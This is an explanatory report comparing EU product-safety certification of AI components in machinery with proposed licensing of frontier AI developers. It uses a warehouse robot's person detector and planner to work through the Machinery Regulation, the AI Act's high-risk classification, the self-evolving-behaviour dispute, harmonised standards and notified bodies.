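# Product-safety certification of AI in machines and devices, and the licensing of frontier AI developers

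## Two ways to regulate: approving a product and licensing a developer

Product-safety certification is how a manufacturer shows that a machine, medical device, vehicle or toy meets the safety law of the market where it will be sold. Licensing of frontier AI developers is a proposed form of regulation that would require companies to get a government's permission to train or release the most capable AI models. The two apply to different companies at different times. They overlap when a manufacturer buys a frontier developer's model and builds it into a machine that can hurt someone, though this is not the case for most products or models.

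A warehouse robot drives under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to the people who pack orders. It weighs about half a tonne when loaded and shares the aisles with people on foot. A small neural network estimates from camera images how likely it is that a person is in the way, and the robot stops if the estimate is high enough. A separate planner turns an instruction such as "bring the units for this order and keep clear of aisle 12" into a sequence of moves. The robot's maker trained the person detector itself, but the planner runs on a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many different tasks and go into many different products. The maker bought access to that model from a frontier developer. Other companies may use the same model to draft contracts or answer customers' emails.

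Both parts got their behaviour from training. A neural network is a long series of calculations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the detector, engineers feed it a picture labelled "person" or "no person", compare its output with the label, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this with a very large number of pictures, without ever writing down what a person looks like. When the error rate is low enough, they usually freeze the parameters and copy them into every robot.

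Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. The robot's maker might train the general-purpose model on a few thousand warehouse instructions, each paired with a good plan. This adjusts the model's parameters for the new job and keeps most of what it could do before.

A learned component is a part of a product that gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules written by an engineer. Real products combine learned components with written rules. An inspector can read the line of code that cuts the robot's motors when the detector's estimate passes a threshold. No such line produces the estimate itself, so the inspector has to look at the training data, run tests, and argue from the results.

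### How a machine reaches the European market

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the European Union's rules for a machine like this. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to the European Parliament and Council's consolidated text, which corrects the originally printed date of 14 January that some guides still repeat. The EU also has a general AI law, the AI Act, but a 2026 amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, exempts machinery from most of the Act's direct application and requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

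The European Parliament and Council wrote the essential requirements as goals and did not prescribe how to meet them. For instance, a stop control must take priority over the start controls, and errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy, its control system must keep it from acting "beyond its defined task and movement space". The requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet a goal, the machine must come as close to it as possible.

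Working out which goals apply is the manufacturer's job, through a risk assessment. The manufacturer

1. fixes the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse;
2. identifies the hazards within those limits;
3. estimates each risk from the severity of the possible injury and its probability;
4. decides which risks need reducing;
5. reduces them in a set order, with safer design ahead of protective devices and protective devices ahead of warnings.

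The robot's maker should therefore first consider whether a slower or lighter machine would do, then rely on the person detector, and only then ask staff to stay out of certain aisles. The assessment must also cover software updates the maker already foresees and interactions between components, so the planner is included even though the maker did not build it.

The first step matters a great deal because "intended use" means use in accordance with the instructions, which the manufacturer writes. The manufacturer therefore sets the limits within which everyone will later judge the machine. The duty to cover foreseeable misuse, which the legislators tie to "readily predictable human behaviour", stops a company from making those limits absurdly narrow. A packer who steps in front of the robot to grab a fallen box is within them, whatever the manual says.

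The robot's maker will normally use harmonised standards to show that the robot meets the goals. These are European technical standards that standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU cites in its Official Journal. A machine built to such a standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take it to meet the essential requirements the standard covers, but no others. The standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer can use its own technical specifications instead. According to *Conformity assessment*, an official EU guide for businesses, it then has to explain in more detail how the product meets the law.

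The next step is conformity assessment, the formal procedure for showing that the machine complies. Manufacturers do this themselves for most machines, including all those outside the 25 categories listed in an annex to the Machinery Regulation. For 19 of these categories, including chainsaws and certain presses, manufacturers can still assess their own machines if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The other six always need a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products. Two of the six concern machine learning in safety functions. Whether the robot's detector belongs in either depends on legal tests for what counts as a safety component and as self-evolving.

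The European Parliament and Council justify self-assessment by saying that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and is best placed to assess them. Requiring an outside assessment for every conveyor and packing machine would also be a heavy burden on small and medium-sized companies, which the Parliament and Council estimate make up about 98% of the machinery sector.

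After the assessment, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the machine's compliance. Before the first sale, it then adds the CE marking, two letters that indicate conformity with EU law. It must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years, and must hand over the source code if an authority gives reasons for needing it to check compliance.

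Other companies in the chain have narrower duties. An importer must make sure that a foreign manufacturer has done the assessment. A distributor must check for the marking, the declaration and the instructions. But a company that sells the robot under its own name takes on all the manufacturer's obligations, and so does a business that makes a substantial modification. This is roughly a change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates enough new risk to require new protective measures. Selling a general-purpose model to a robot maker does not make a frontier developer the manufacturer, importer or distributor of a machine.

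Public authorities act mostly after the sale, through market surveillance. When a national authority has sufficient reason to believe that a machine presents a risk, it evaluates the machine and can require the company to correct the fault. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban sales or have the machines withdrawn or recalled. It can also act against a machine that meets every essential requirement but is still dangerous, which is useful when nobody knew what requirements to write.

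Authorities do not check products very often. Ashton's *European product act*, a 2026 briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that they checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. The Commission itself calls market surveillance "insufficient". The rate is probably lower for warehouse robots, since Orgalim, a trade association for Europe's technology industries, complains that national authorities concentrate on consumer goods. Self-assessment is reasonable if someone catches the manufacturers who do it badly, but for industrial machines it relies heavily on manufacturers' fear of liability and of losing customers.

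Ashton also cites the Commission's own evaluation, which found that the common 2008 framework behind EU product laws centres on the moment a product first goes on the market. The evaluators were thinking of repair and recycling, but this focus matters at least as much for a robot whose planner may change every few months.

### What a licence is

Licensing makes an activity unlawful without prior permission from a regulator, which can attach conditions to that permission, suspend it or withdraw it. For example, nobody may drive on a public road until an examiner has tested them. The licence can carry conditions, such as wearing glasses, and a driver can lose it for driving drunk. The car is approved separately, regardless of who will drive it.

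A rule counts as licensing only if a company must get permission before going ahead and can later lose that permission. People often use the word loosely for weaker measures. Under a registration rule, a company gives an authority its name and some facts about what it does, but doesn't need the authority's approval to carry on. Under a transparency duty, the company must publish or report something, such as the results of its safety tests. It breaks the law if it hides the results or lies about them, but it may go ahead with a model even if the results are alarming.

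Approval of a single product also involves waiting for a yes. There the yes attaches to a design. A manufacturer whose machine falls into one of the six strict categories cannot lawfully sell it without a notified body's involvement, and in that narrow sense it needs permission. But the permission covers that machine. It does not entitle the company to build whatever it likes next, and a refusal does not shut the company down. (The line blurs a little, because one of the available procedures has the notified body approve the manufacturer's quality system.)

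Everything else needs no permission. Canada's Trade Commissioner Service tells exporters that no European organisation authorises use of the CE mark, and Centexbel, a Belgian textile research centre, tells manufacturers that they need no licence to affix it. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement, which an authority may later dispute.

### Why one regime does not replace the other

The EU would have trouble putting a frontier developer's model through the same steps as other products, because the risk assessment starts from a product's intended use. The assessor of a machine asks whether it is safe for that use, and every later step, from the list of hazards to the choice of standard, depends on the answer to what the use is. The European Parliament and Council define machinery as linked parts joined together "for a specific application". A general-purpose model has no specific application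 when its developer trains it, and customers will go on finding new ones for years after release. The developer could write a narrow intended use into its terms, but it would then have to deal with all the foreseeable misuse by everyone who can reach the model, so it would still face an open-ended range of uses.

Timing is another obstacle. Product duties start to apply when a product goes on sale or into service. Some of the harms that worry advocates of licensing could come earlier, for example if someone steals a model from the developer before its release. To act at that stage, a regulator needs authority over training. A licensing regulator therefore has to decide whether a company may train or release a model whose uses nobody yet knows. The regulator would have to look at things that a machinery assessor has little reason to examine, such as how well the company guards its models and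 whether it would notice a dangerous ability in one of them. The comparison with driving fails here, because a driving examiner knows what driving is and can watch the applicant do it.

The number of companies is another reason to regulate the two industries differently. Europe has a great many machinery makers, and most of their products are variations on known designs, so a regime that lets them proceed without prior permission and punishes failures imposes little burden and mostly works. Very few companies train frontier models, so requiring prior permission from them is administratively feasible in a way that requiring it for every packing machine is not, although feasibility alone does not show that it would be worthwhile.

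A licence would do little to protect the packer in the aisle, however. A developer with excellent security and careful testing might still supply a model that plans badly around pallet trucks. Whether the robot can brake in time depends on its load, the floor and the delay between camera and motor, and the people who know those figures work for the robot's maker.

This raises two questions. The first is whether product law can judge learned components at all. Its method assumes that an engineer can list the ways a part can fail and show that each is under control. The requirement that errors in control logic not lead to hazardous situations makes sense for a relay or a page of code, but it is much harder to apply to a network that will, in a small share of cases, fail to recognise a person in front of it. The second question is what both regimes would miss. A licensing regulator could examine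 the developer for months without learning that a customer uses its model to steer half a tonne of shelving past people on foot. The robot's maker can assess the whole machine and still not know how the developer trained the planner's model or when the developer plans to replace it.

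## Which learned components the law treats as safety-critical

Two EU laws, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, determine whether the warehouse robot's person detector and planner face strict rules. The answer depends on the role each component plays in the robot and on whether the product needs an outside assessment anyway. Having learned from data is not enough by itself. For the detector, the answer depends on a phrase in the Machinery Regulation that has no official definition.

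### The AI Act's two conditions

"High-risk" is the AI Act's category for systems that are lawful but have to meet strict requirements, for example on training data, documentation and human oversight. Under Article 6(1), an AI system in a physical product is high-risk only if both of these are true:

1. The system is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, or it is such a product itself.
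2. The product law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI Act builds on the risk ranking in existing product law and does not change a product's risk profile. If that law never requires more than the manufacturer's own check, the AI inside the product is not classified as high-risk, however much the product's safety depends on it.

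The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. Under the new Article 3(14), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure endangers people or property. The robot's detector qualifies because of its purpose. The Commission's example is almost the same device, a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop.

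Purpose alone would be a weak test, because the company that provides the system states that purpose in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The failure test makes it harder to avoid the classification through careful wording. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if the appliance's design lets a malfunction produce carbon monoxide. A system that only learns when a household likes its heating on is not a safety component, because its failure would at worst leave people uncomfortable or raise their bills.

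"Failure" here includes wrong outputs, late outputs and gradual loss of performance, as well as outright breakdown. The Commission adds that the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, but it gives no probability threshold.

The legislators thought the old definition was unclear and risked sweeping in too many systems. They therefore also added three paragraphs to Article 6:

- Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only convenience, automation, quality control, efficiency or similar ends unrelated to safety.
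- Article 6(1b) brings back any such system whose failure would endanger health and safety.
- Article 6(1c) deals with the outside assessment. If a product needs one solely because of other risks, such as radio interference, that assessment does not make its AI high-risk. The robot's wireless link is therefore irrelevant.

Article 6(1b) reverses much of the exemption in Article 6(1a). The gas tuner was a safety component in the Commission's May draft, and it still is under the July text. Systems that endanger only property may no longer be covered, because Article 3(14) mentions danger to property and Article 6(1b) does not. An efficiency feature that could ruin stock but never hurt anyone might now fall outside the category, although a court could still decide that ruining stock is "safety-related".

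### Machinery's move from Section A to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, a manufacturer with a high-risk system has to meet the Act's requirements as well as the product law's. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU writes corresponding requirements into the product law instead. The 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

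The parts of the AI Act that still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery are few. Article 6(1) still decides which systems are high-risk. Article 60a lets a member state allow real-world testing of such systems before sale, under a plan that the company agrees with an authority. Articles 102 to 112 mostly amend other EU laws or deal with transition and review. (The legislators left the definition of "safety component" and the three new paragraphs of Article 6 off this list. Nobody can apply Article 6(1) without the definition, so presumably they come with it.)

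The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the essential requirements. It must do this through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power the legislators have given it. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The European Union's legislators ask for a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act, and the new requirements have to apply by 2 August 2028.

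| Date | What covers AI in a newly sold machine |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The 2006 Machinery Directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, with its own provisions on self-evolving systems |
| From 2 August 2028 | The Machinery Regulation plus the delegated requirements, for high-risk systems only |

For a little over 18 months, the European Union's Machinery Regulation applies without the AI Act's high-risk classification for products, which does not apply until August 2028. No machine can be high-risk in the legal sense before then. Under the Regulation, every control system must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. If the machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, it must also be possible to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year, and to correct the machine at any time. None of these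 duties concerns the quality of the training data, the likely source of a person detector's worst faults.

The Commission is obliged to meet the 2028 date for the delegated act. Parliament and the Council can block the act by objecting within two months of receiving it, or four if they extend the period. No substitute requirements apply if the act is late. If standards are late, however, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act until machinery has its own AI standards.

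Older designs may have more time to comply. Article 111 of the AI Act, which still applies to machinery, exempts AI systems already on the market before the high-risk rules start, and further units of the same model, until the design changes significantly. But this exemption is from the AI Act, and the new requirements will be in the Machinery Regulation. The legislators did not say whether a robot model first sold in 2027 would keep its exemption, so the Commission should settle this in the delegated act.

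### The argument over the move

For a robot maker, the case for moving machinery out of Section A is that staying there would have meant doing much of the same work twice. The Machinery Regulation already requires the maker to assess risks, document the design and protect the control system against tampering, and the AI Act has its own version of each duty. The cost of a second set of paperwork matters in a sector made up mostly of small companies. Machinery assessors would also have needed a second designation, because only organisations designated under the AI Act may carry out assessments under it. The European Union's legislators cite potential "overlaps" and the specific nature of machinery as their reasons for the move.

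Opponents of the move can cite the same regulation. Five recitals before they mention overlaps, the legislators write that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable model behaviour and poor robustness. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the rules but which aren't rules themselves. The Act already let manufacturers build its risk and quality management into the systems they run for other laws. As late as May, the European Commission described this as a single compliance framework that avoided any possible duplication.

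The Commission can exempt products that stayed in Section A from individual AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equal protection, and it must specify those cases by August 2027. It is not obvious why the legislators needed to remove machinery from Section A altogether instead of using this narrower approach.

A critic can also point out that the move leaves two matters open. The delegated act has to reflect a specific list of AI Act provisions, but the list omits Article 25, which covers what the supplier of an AI model owes the company that builds it into a product. The new requirements will also address only health and safety, whereas the AI Act protects fundamental rights too. Safety and rights often overlap for a person detector, since one that misses wheelchair users more often than other people is both dangerous and discriminatory. They overlap less for a machine that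 monitors how fast its operator works.

The duplication argument is good on procedure, since one law and one assessment are easier to deal with than two. It is weaker on content, because the Commission is required to restore most of it. Whether machinery will have less protection depends on a text the Commission has yet to adopt. The move also left in place the condition that a product's AI can be high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. For machinery, that condition depends on the undefined phrase.

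### Does a frozen network have "self-evolving behaviour"?

Part A of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I lists the six categories of product that a notified body must always assess. Entry 5 covers safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Entry 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of the same kind, if those systems have not been sold separately, and the notified body assesses only those systems.

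The in-house detector could fall only under entry 6. The Machinery Regulation defines "safety component" more narrowly than the AI Act does, in part by requiring that a company sell the component independently. The robot's maker built the detector for its own robot, so the detector is a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

The robot's component ensures a safety function and uses machine learning. Whether it has self-evolving behaviour is disputed, because the maker froze its parameters before selling the robot. A narrow reading of "self-evolving" covers only systems that keep learning in use, while a broad reading also covers networks that a manufacturer trained once and then froze.

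The wording favours the narrow reading. If machine learning were enough, the legislators would not have needed to add "self-evolving", and a model with fixed parameters is hard to describe as evolving. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. Other parts of the Regulation also seem to be written for machines that change. The risk assessment has to cover hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life, and the rules for control systems refer to the machine's "learning phase" and to settings that it generates itself.

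The broad reading fits the law's purpose better. In recital 54, the European Union's legislators explain that these systems need an outside assessor because their data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity can make harm more likely and more severe. None of those four characteristics requires a system to learn after sale. A detector that stops learning before sale depends on its training data as much as one that keeps learning, and is just as hard to interpret. The general criteria for Part A also support the broad reading. A category belongs there if it presents a serious risk and, for example, standards are lacking or the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology are uncertain.

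Both sides can cite recital 55, which excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can no longer learn, which supports the narrow reading. But software must also be programmed to fall under the exclusion, and it is hard to argue that someone programmed a network when no engineer wrote its decision rule.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for the broad reading, a "capability-based" approach under which a system still counts if it learned before deployment and adapts its behaviour on the basis of that learning. Intertek sells assessments, so it would gain if more machines needed one. It also points out that only a small subset of AI applications keep updating their parameters in operation. The share is probably smaller still among safety functions, since few engineers would let a person detector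 change its own parameters in service. The narrow reading would therefore leave entries 5 and 6 nearly empty. That would be strange for provisions on what Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, counts as a central feature of the Regulation, though legislators do sometimes write rules for technology that hardly exists yet.

The text alone does not settle which reading is correct. A court would probably choose the narrow reading if it started from the wording, but it could reasonably choose the broad one if it started from recital 54. Periodic retraining adds to the uncertainty. If the maker retrains the detector on new pictures every few months and sends the result to every robot, the behaviour changes, but an engineer changes it, and "self-" seems to imply that the system changes itself.

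Manufacturers have been waiting for the official guide to the Machinery Regulation to settle which learned components count as safety-critical. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI in safety functions, which had led the subgroup's leader to draft a base text for everyone to comment on. The AI draft still lacked the Editorial Group's full approval in October. According to *News on the future guide for the Machinery Regulation*, a page that the compliance-software company IBF Solutions last updated on 11 November, the machinery expert group approved four draft chapters on 5 November, covering tampering, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines.

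The complete guide is officially due before the end of 2026, which would give manufacturers a few weeks at best to use it before the Regulation applies. It also won't be binding. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), officials described the guide as purely supportive, and in a separate discussion about seat belts, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text.

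### Whether a frozen detector escapes

The dispute affects not only who assesses the robot but also whether its detector can be high-risk under Article 6(1). If the narrow reading is right, entry 6 does not apply, because the robot's maker trained the detector once, froze it and built it in. Mobile warehouse robots are not among the other 24 categories, so nothing requires an outside assessment of the robot. Its detector therefore cannot be high-risk, and the requirements that the Commission has to write for 2028 do not apply to it, even though its only function is to stop half a tonne of machinery from hitting people.

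If the maker instead buys the detector from a sensor company as a finished safety device, the European Commission's draft guidelines would treat it as high-risk even if it never learns again. Protective devices that detect people are in Part B of the machinery annex, which lists 19 categories of product that manufacturers may assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards. The Commission still counts Part B products, like those in Part A, as requiring third-party assessment. It reasons that they are subject to enhanced scrutiny, because the manufacturer may skip the notified body only by following those standards.

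Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, a law firm's briefing, calls the Commission's interpretation "expansive" and warns that it brings in substantially more systems than a straightforward reading of the Act. That description is fair, but the July amendments give the interpretation some support. Under them, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may still use self-assessment based on standards where the product law offers it. This passage would serve little purpose if the option to self-assess took the product out of the high-risk category. The support is weaker for machinery, however, because the passage concerns Section A, which machinery has just left.

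None of this applies to a detector that the robot's maker built for itself, because the protective devices in Part B are products sold separately. Legislators deliberately closed this gap for self-evolving systems by adding entry 6 alongside entry 5, but they wrote no equivalent entry for Part B. So on the narrow reading, the same frozen network in the same robot is high-risk if a supplier sells it as a device, but not if the robot's maker trains it. Machinery law already treats ordinary laser scanners unevenly in the same way, but there the difference affects only the assessment procedure. For AI, it would also determine whether any of the AI-specific requirements apply.

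The inference therefore holds for the in-house detector if the narrow reading is right, but fails for the bought one if the Commission's view of Part B survives. Both conditions are uncertain. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, the day before the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal. The draft does not discuss frozen networks. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the companion part on general principles, acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

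Even if the AI requirements did not apply to the in-house detector, its maker would still have to show that errors in the control system don't create hazards, and that protective devices "remain fully effective or give a stop command". The maker would assess this itself, with no outside check and no specific duty to examine the training data.

The Commission could solve the problem without waiting for a court by using its power to add categories to the machinery annex, in this case one for embedded person detectors that rely on machine learning. When it considers a change, however, it has to look at evidence of past harm, including at least four years of accident data, and new technology has little of this evidence. At the April meeting, the Commission also acknowledged shortcomings in its existing accident data, and industry representatives argued that any addition should come with a review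 of existing categories for removal.

### The planner

The planner's purpose is to move stock efficiently, which is not a safety function. But its failure can injure people, for example if it sends the robot quickly down an aisle full of packers and the detector misses one of them. The maker could reply that a bad plan alone endangers nobody, because the detector and a fixed speed limit will catch the planner's mistakes. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence that those protections work independently of the planner. Since the detector will sometimes fail to recognise a person, the planner is probably a safety component under the AI Act. This applies even if the model runs on the frontier developer's servers, because the European Commission considers that a remote service can also be high-risk.

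An instruction such as "keep clear of aisle 12" could also change how machinery law treats the planner. If the aisle is closed because people are repairing the floor there, the manufacturer is relying on the planner to protect them, so the planner has taken on a safety function. Entry 6 could then apply directly to the planner, subject to the same dispute about self-evolving behaviour. The manufacturer can avoid this by enforcing aisle closures with a written rule that the planner cannot override.

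The table shows the likely results once the rules apply in August 2028, assuming both parts are frozen and the planner has no safety function.

| Component | Only systems that keep learning are self-evolving | Frozen networks are self-evolving too |
|---|---|---|
| Detector built by the robot's maker | Not high-risk | High-risk, notified body required |
| Detector bought as a separate safety device | High-risk on the Commission's draft view, self-assessment possible | High-risk, notified body required for the device |
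| Planner, with an in-house detector | Not high-risk | Unclear |

The unclear case comes from the wording of entry 6. On the broad reading, the in-house detector makes the robot a machine that needs assessment by a notified body, but "in respect only of those systems", which means the detector. Under Article 6(1), a safety component is high-risk if the product it belongs to must undergo third-party assessment. One can equally argue that the robot must undergo it, so its planner is high-risk, or that only the detector must, so the planner is not. The Commission's draft guidelines do not cover partial assessments of this kind. On the second view, a notified body could approve the robot's ability to detect people without examining the model that decides where the robot goes.

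## How standards and outside assessors establish conformity

The Machinery Regulation requires that errors in control logic not lead to hazardous situations, but this is too general to test a person detector against. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such requirements into tests and limits, and a notified body is meant to check the result where legislators did not want to leave that to the manufacturer. The standards for AI are late, and without them a manufacturer that could otherwise assess its own product may have to hire an outside assessor, who also has no agreed standard to work from.

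### From a request to the Official Journal

Three private organisations write Europe's harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC cover machinery and AI between them, and ETSI covers telecommunications. A standard normally takes this route:

1. The European Commission consults the member states and sends the organisations a request that names the law and the requirements to cover.
2. A technical committee drafts the text. National standards bodies nominate its experts, many of whom work for manufacturers.
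3. A consultant under contract to the Commission compares the draft with the legal requirements, using an annex (Annex Z) that matches each clause to the requirement it serves.
4. The national bodies open the draft to public comment and vote on it.
5. The Commission checks the final text and publishes its reference in the Official Journal.

The presumption of conformity begins only when the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal. A manufacturer can follow the standard before then, but authorities don't have to accept this as compliance. The standard's Annex Z determines which requirements the presumption covers. Under a new template described in the European Commission's minutes of the April 2026 machinery meeting, drafters will have to list every essential requirement, which should make it easier to see any that the standard doesn't cover.

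In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case involving the Irish builder James Elliott, that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. This gave the Commission a strong reason to read drafts closely, and Ashton lists the Court's judgments among the reasons standards are delivered more slowly. A standard now takes six years on average, according to a Commission estimate in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

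A member state or the European Parliament can file a formal objection to a standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to it. France has objected to the 2013 standard for ride-on lawnmowers, citing data on rollover accidents. According to the European Commission, other states agreed in April that there were safety gaps, but some wanted more talks, so the matter went to the next meeting. This suggests that a standard that let person detectors miss too many people could stay in force until there was data on the resulting injuries.

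### The supply of standards

Manufacturers could use about 800 harmonised standards under the old Machinery Directive, about half of which were also international standards. The standards do not carry over automatically to the new regulation. Technical committees have to compare each one with the regulation in a gap analysis. By April they had submitted 665 analyses, another 60 to 80 were pending, and a smaller batch was due by the end of September.

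Most ordinary machines should therefore have a standard to follow. The gaps are in the requirements that legislators added. The European Commission told the April meeting that it would restrict the references to old standards where they don't cover new or updated requirements, and gave AI safety as an example. A restricted standard might still create a presumption of conformity for a machine's guards and emergency stop, but not for its learned component. Some stakeholders suggested that when a committee and a consultant disagree, the Commission should adopt the more restrictive option. This would get standards into the Official Journal sooner but could leave more of each machine uncovered.

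Restrictions can also determine who assesses a product. For example, if the standard for separately sold person detectors excludes AI, a manufacturer whose detector relies on a neural network must have a notified body assess it, however "self-evolving" is eventually interpreted.

CEN and CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 is writing the standards for the AI Act. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, describe where the main drafts stood early in the year:

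| Draft | Subject | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Public enquiry completed in January |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Working draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Working draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Working draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Working draft |
| prEN 18283 | Bias management | Working draft |
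| prEN 18284 | Dataset quality and governance | Working draft |

A supporting draft, prEN 18281, deals with evaluating computer vision and is probably the closest to what the robot's maker needs. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026, and agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote. Even if they meet that target, the Commission still has to check the texts and cite them. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules for products to August 2028 partly because the standards were delayed. A suitable standard for the planner may take longer, since Nannini and colleagues cite a report in which the Future Society, a think tank, expected the standards to fall short on AI agents.

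If standards are not produced, the Commission can issue its own technical rules, called common specifications, which create the same presumption of conformity. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the Machinery Regulation among seven laws to amend on digitalisation and common specifications. Ashton reports that negotiators reached a deal in June. The Commission may act without first asking the standards bodies only as a last resort, and it must report on the alternatives that failed. It has this power for 48 months.

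Industry groups object that the process for writing these specifications is unclear. *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, adds that nobody has resolved who holds the copyright. For neural networks, a shortage of expertise may be a bigger problem, because the Commission would probably need help from many of the same specialists who are already late with the standards.

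### How a notified body would assess the robot

A manufacturer whose product is in one of the six strictest machinery categories can choose between three procedures:

- **Type examination with production control.** A notified body examines the design and a specimen, and certifies the type. The manufacturer then makes sure that every unit it builds matches the type.
- **Full quality assurance.** The notified body approves the manufacturer's system for designing, building and testing its machines, and audits it periodically.
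- **Unit verification.** The notified body examines and tests each individual machine, which makes sense for a one-off press but not for hundreds of identical robots.

If frozen networks do count as self-evolving, the robot's detector needs an outside assessment, and type examination would be the obvious choice. Its production half is unusually easy for a network, because every copy of a frozen file is identical and the maker can prove it with a checksum. The cameras are harder to keep identical, and a slightly different lens or mounting angle changes the images the network receives.

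The maker would apply to one notified body and send it the technical documentation and a specimen robot. The documentation must contain the risk assessment, the test reports and a list of the standards applied. For an autonomous machine whose safety depends on sensor data, the Machinery Regulation also requires a description, "where appropriate", of the system's capabilities and limitations and of the data, development, testing and validation processes. An assessor who has only a description of the training data could read that the pictures cover "typical warehouse conditions" without learning that hardly any show a person crouching.

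The assessor would then check that the specimen matches the file and test it. Some tests cover ordinary machine safety, such as checking that the motors stop if someone covers the camera or the detector's software crashes. Others require judgement about a network, such as which clothing, postures and lighting to try, and how many misses are too many.

If satisfied, the notified body would issue a type-examination certificate for the detector alone. Certifying it separately is awkward because how early the detector must detect a person depends on the robot's braking distance. The notified body would have to either accept the maker's braking figures or test a part of the robot that it isn't certifying.

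Machines that already have a certificate under the old directive can keep it until it expires. According to the European Commission, any of these machines that must meet new AI or cybersecurity requirements can get a supplementary certificate that covers only those requirements.

### When AI requires an outside assessor

Article 43(3) of the AI Act sets the assessment rules for products that, unlike machinery, stayed in Section A. Under these rules, a missing standard can make a large difference. For a child's ride-on car that uses a camera to brake before a collision, for example, toy law lets the manufacturer do its own assessment if harmonised standards cover everything relevant.

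Manufacturers keep this option when they add AI to a product. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, they do not have to hire a notified body "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system". A toy goes through a single assessment under toy law, which must also cover the AI Act's technical requirements and the provider's quality management.

The same paragraph, however, lets the manufacturer assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If even one requirement has neither a standard listed in the Official Journal nor a common specification, the manufacturer cannot assess itself. The toy maker would then need a notified body because the standards were unfinished, and this would cost it just as much as a rule requiring a notified body for all AI.

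Annex VII of the Act gives strong powers to a notified body acting under Article 43(3). The body can demand full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant. If the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. When everything else has proved insufficient, it can ask for the trained model and its parameters.

The AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law do not include Article 43 or Annex VII. An assessor could therefore insist on seeing the training pictures for a toy car but would have no equivalent AI-specific right for a half-tonne robot. The difference is smaller in practice, since a machinery assessor can refuse a certificate if the evidence is insufficient. But an assessor who could lose the client to a competitor will find it easier to ask for data when the law clearly requires it.

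### Designation and capacity

To become a notified body, an organisation applies to the notifying authority in its country. The authority checks the organisation's independence, staff and competence, then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object. The 2026 amendments allow a single application to cover both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for one.

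The European Union's amendments also introduced codes that limit what each body may assess under the AI Act. Some codes refer to the product law and others to the technology. A body that assesses the ride-on car would need AIP 0102, for toys, and AIH 0204, for systems that process images and video. Systems built on general-purpose models have a separate code, AIH 0301, so experience with cameras would not qualify a body to assess something like the robot's planner.

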